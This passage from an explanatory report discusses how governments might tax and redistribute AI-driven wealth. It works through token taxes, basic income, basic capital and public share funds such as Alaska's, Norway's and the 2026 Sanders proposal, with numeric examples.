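Existing corporation tax could be a starting point, since it already applies to non-human legal persons. But companies can deduct interest and the wear on their machines, which exempts much of the ordinary return on capital. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a harvesting tax would have to apply to that return.

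### Why a tax on AI services could fade

A *token tax* is a tax on the output of AI models, which companies measure in tokens, or small pieces of text. Growiec and colleagues argue that it could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax in the short run, because fewer people own AI software than own capital. They expect this effect to disappear later, as income shifts from software to scarce computers and robots.

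For example, suppose output is 100 and AI software earns 20. A 30 per cent tax on that income raises 6. If output later grows tenfold but software earns only 1 per cent of it, or 10, the same tax raises 3. By then computers and robots might earn 90 per cent of output, or 900, so a 10 per cent tax on their income would raise 90.

This conclusion depends on what the tax covers. Growiec and colleagues treat income from software separately from income from hardware, but the price of a token normally covers both. If a customer pays $1 for an answer and 95 cents pays for chips and electricity, a tax on the full price covers the hardware too. It would therefore keep raising money for longer than a tax on software profits. A company that kept a monopoly on the best software could also continue to earn a large share of income.

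Korinek and Lockwood favour token taxes only on sales to consumers. If an engineering firm had to pay the tax on every calculation it bought, it might do without useful calculations or design worse machines. Korinek and Lockwood would likewise tax a household's robot cleaning service but not factory robots, at least until AI systems own much of the capital.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is more complicated to tax than a factory machine because it is intangible, easy to move and part of many different services.

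### Basic income and how it should rise

A *universal basic income* is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Growiec and colleagues report that in trials it has generally had small effects on how much people work and has improved their wellbeing. No country has adopted one permanently. The trials took place in economies where other people still worked and paid taxes, so they provide little evidence about how to finance a basic income after full automation.

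The payment has to rise over time. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggest tying it to total output or capital. A payment set at 23 per cent of output per person would rise tenfold if output per person did. Owners of capital would have a reason to press for slower increases, since each one would come out of their income.

Tying the payment to prices would maintain people's real income, though not their share of total income, but only if the index tracked the prices of necessities. Suppose the government uses a general price index that falls by 2 per cent a year because chips and software are getting cheaper, while food, housing and heating rise by 4 per cent a year. After 20 years the payment would buy less than a third as much of those necessities. An index based on what people need to live would avoid this, although the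 cost to the government would then rise with the price of land and energy.

### Basic capital

*Universal basic capital* makes every person a part-owner of capital instead of giving them a cash payment. In one version, which Garman proposed in 2025 and Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies would have to transfer part of their stock to a public fund. The fund would issue an equal number of "supershares" to everyone. To discourage companies from moving abroad, the fund could base each company's contribution on its sales in the country.

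Such shares rise in value automatically as capital grows. Like the AI shares discussed earlier, they would also insure against falling wages, but people would not have to buy them.

According to Growiec and colleagues, people should not be able to sell their shares, because ownership would soon become concentrated again. Suppose each share pays $1,000 a year and investors want a return of 5 per cent. Someone in debt could sell a share for $20,000 but would then lose that income. Patient AI buyers could make selling much more tempting, since a fall in the required return from 2 to 0.5 per cent, as in the earlier example, quadruples the price. The rule would also have to stop lenders from taking shares as security for a loan.

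The restriction would prevent people from using the capital to pay for an operation or start a business. Shareholders would also need a right to regular dividends, because a company run by an AI system could otherwise reinvest every dollar, leaving millions of people with valuable property that they could neither sell nor live on. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might even have to limit how fast people spend their other wealth, to keep them from using up capital that they and their heirs will need forever.

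### Public funds that exist and funds that governments are considering

Alaska and Norway already invest oil income in publicly owned funds. Alaska's fund pays each resident about $1,000 to $2,000 a year, and Norway's is worth about $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds roughly $410,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. A 5 per cent return would be just enough to give everyone $20,000 a year, though Norway spends the money on public services instead of handing it out. Not every country could copy this, because $410,000 for every person on Earth would be several times the world's present wealth.

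The yearly dividend Alaska pays its residents is only 5 to 10 per cent of what a person would need to live on, and it depends on politics. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders published a bill to create a similar fund from AI companies. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would hand over half their stock, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. To pay everyone $20,000 a year at that rate, it would have to be about 19 times as large. The plan also includes money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*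 (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the bill would give the government votes and seats on company boards along with the stock, and that companies might challenge the law as unconstitutional. TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

Economists also object that taxing existing wealth could discourage new investment. A one-time transfer of stock does not discourage investment that has already happened, but investors may fear a second transfer. Korinek and Lockwood consider this a reason to prefer public shareholdings that governments build up in advance.

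President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Divided equally, that is about $176 per American, which would pay about $9 a year at a 5 per cent return. Axios also points out that the stakes would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. The government might then hesitate to tax them or cap their computing power.

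American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* reports that OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 and might donate shares to start it. An executive order of February 2025 had already called for an American sovereign wealth fund. Prospect reports that economists warn such a fund would add to the national debt, because the government already spends more than it collects. This objection applies if the government buys the shares, but not if companies donate them or pay a tax in stock.

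Some officials would rather put the shares into "Trump accounts", which a 2025 law created for children. The government pays $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. By the child's 18th birthday, that deposit would grow to about $2,400 at a 5 per cent annual return, or $26,600 at 20 per cent. The owner can then start withdrawing the money, so the accounts lack the protection that Growiec and colleagues recommend for basic capital.

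Britain launched a £500 million AI investment fund in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is meant to support British start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. The fund amounts to about £7 per resident, too little to add much to anyone's income.

### Taxing land and energy

A land tax is attractive when capital is mobile, because it does not reduce the amount of land and owners cannot move their land to another country. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other fixed factors, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and perhaps unique collections of data.

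At present a land tax would raise too little. If natural resources received 5 per cent of American income, the share that Trammell and Patel estimate for the world, a tax that took all of it would raise about $4,400 per person. But if output grew tenfold and that share rose to 50 per cent, taking only half of the income from natural resources would raise about $220,000 per person. A land tax would therefore become most useful in the situation Korinek fears, where machines are abundant and land is scarce.

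Tax officials would have to separate the value of land from the value of what people have built on it. If they taxed irrigation systems as though they were land, farmers would build less irrigation.

An energy tax is relatively easy to collect because meters already record electricity use. Households would pay it too, but the government could return the money to them. Suppose an average household uses 10,000 kWh a year, data centres use as much as all households combined, and the tax is 5 cents per kWh. Each household would pay $500 and, if the government shared the revenue equally, receive $1,000. Unlike a land tax, an energy tax can discourage companies from building power stations and so prolong an electricity shortage.

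### Korinek's three options

Korinek listed three long-term policies in his 2018 slides. A government could give people a subsistence income, reserve certain property rights for humans, or steer technological progress. All three address the competition for fixed factors described earlier.

The first two policies work differently in the earlier example of the wheat field, where a power company's demand for land raised the price of wheat from $8 to $28 a bushel. Taxing the landlord would not lower the price, because the company would still outbid the farmer. The government would have to pay people enough to buy wheat at $28. If it instead reserved enough land for growing food, wheat could stay near $8, even for people whose payments had not kept up with prices, but the company could not use that land to produce solar power.

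Reserved land would need the same protection against sale as basic capital. It would also need a government willing to enforce the reservation, which the Cherokee did not have.

Governments could steer innovation towards inventions that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, for example by taxing robots and funding other research. Korinek and Lockwood expect this to stop working once human labour has lost most of its value, but they think governments should still encourage inventions that make the things people consume cheaper.

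If better farming and building methods cut a person's subsistence cost from $20,000 to $10,000 a year, the wealth needed to live on a 5 per cent return would fall from $400,000 to $200,000. A basic income that covered subsistence would take half as large a share of output, and growing food on less land would ease competition with machines for land. People with no income would still need someone to pay the remaining $10,000.
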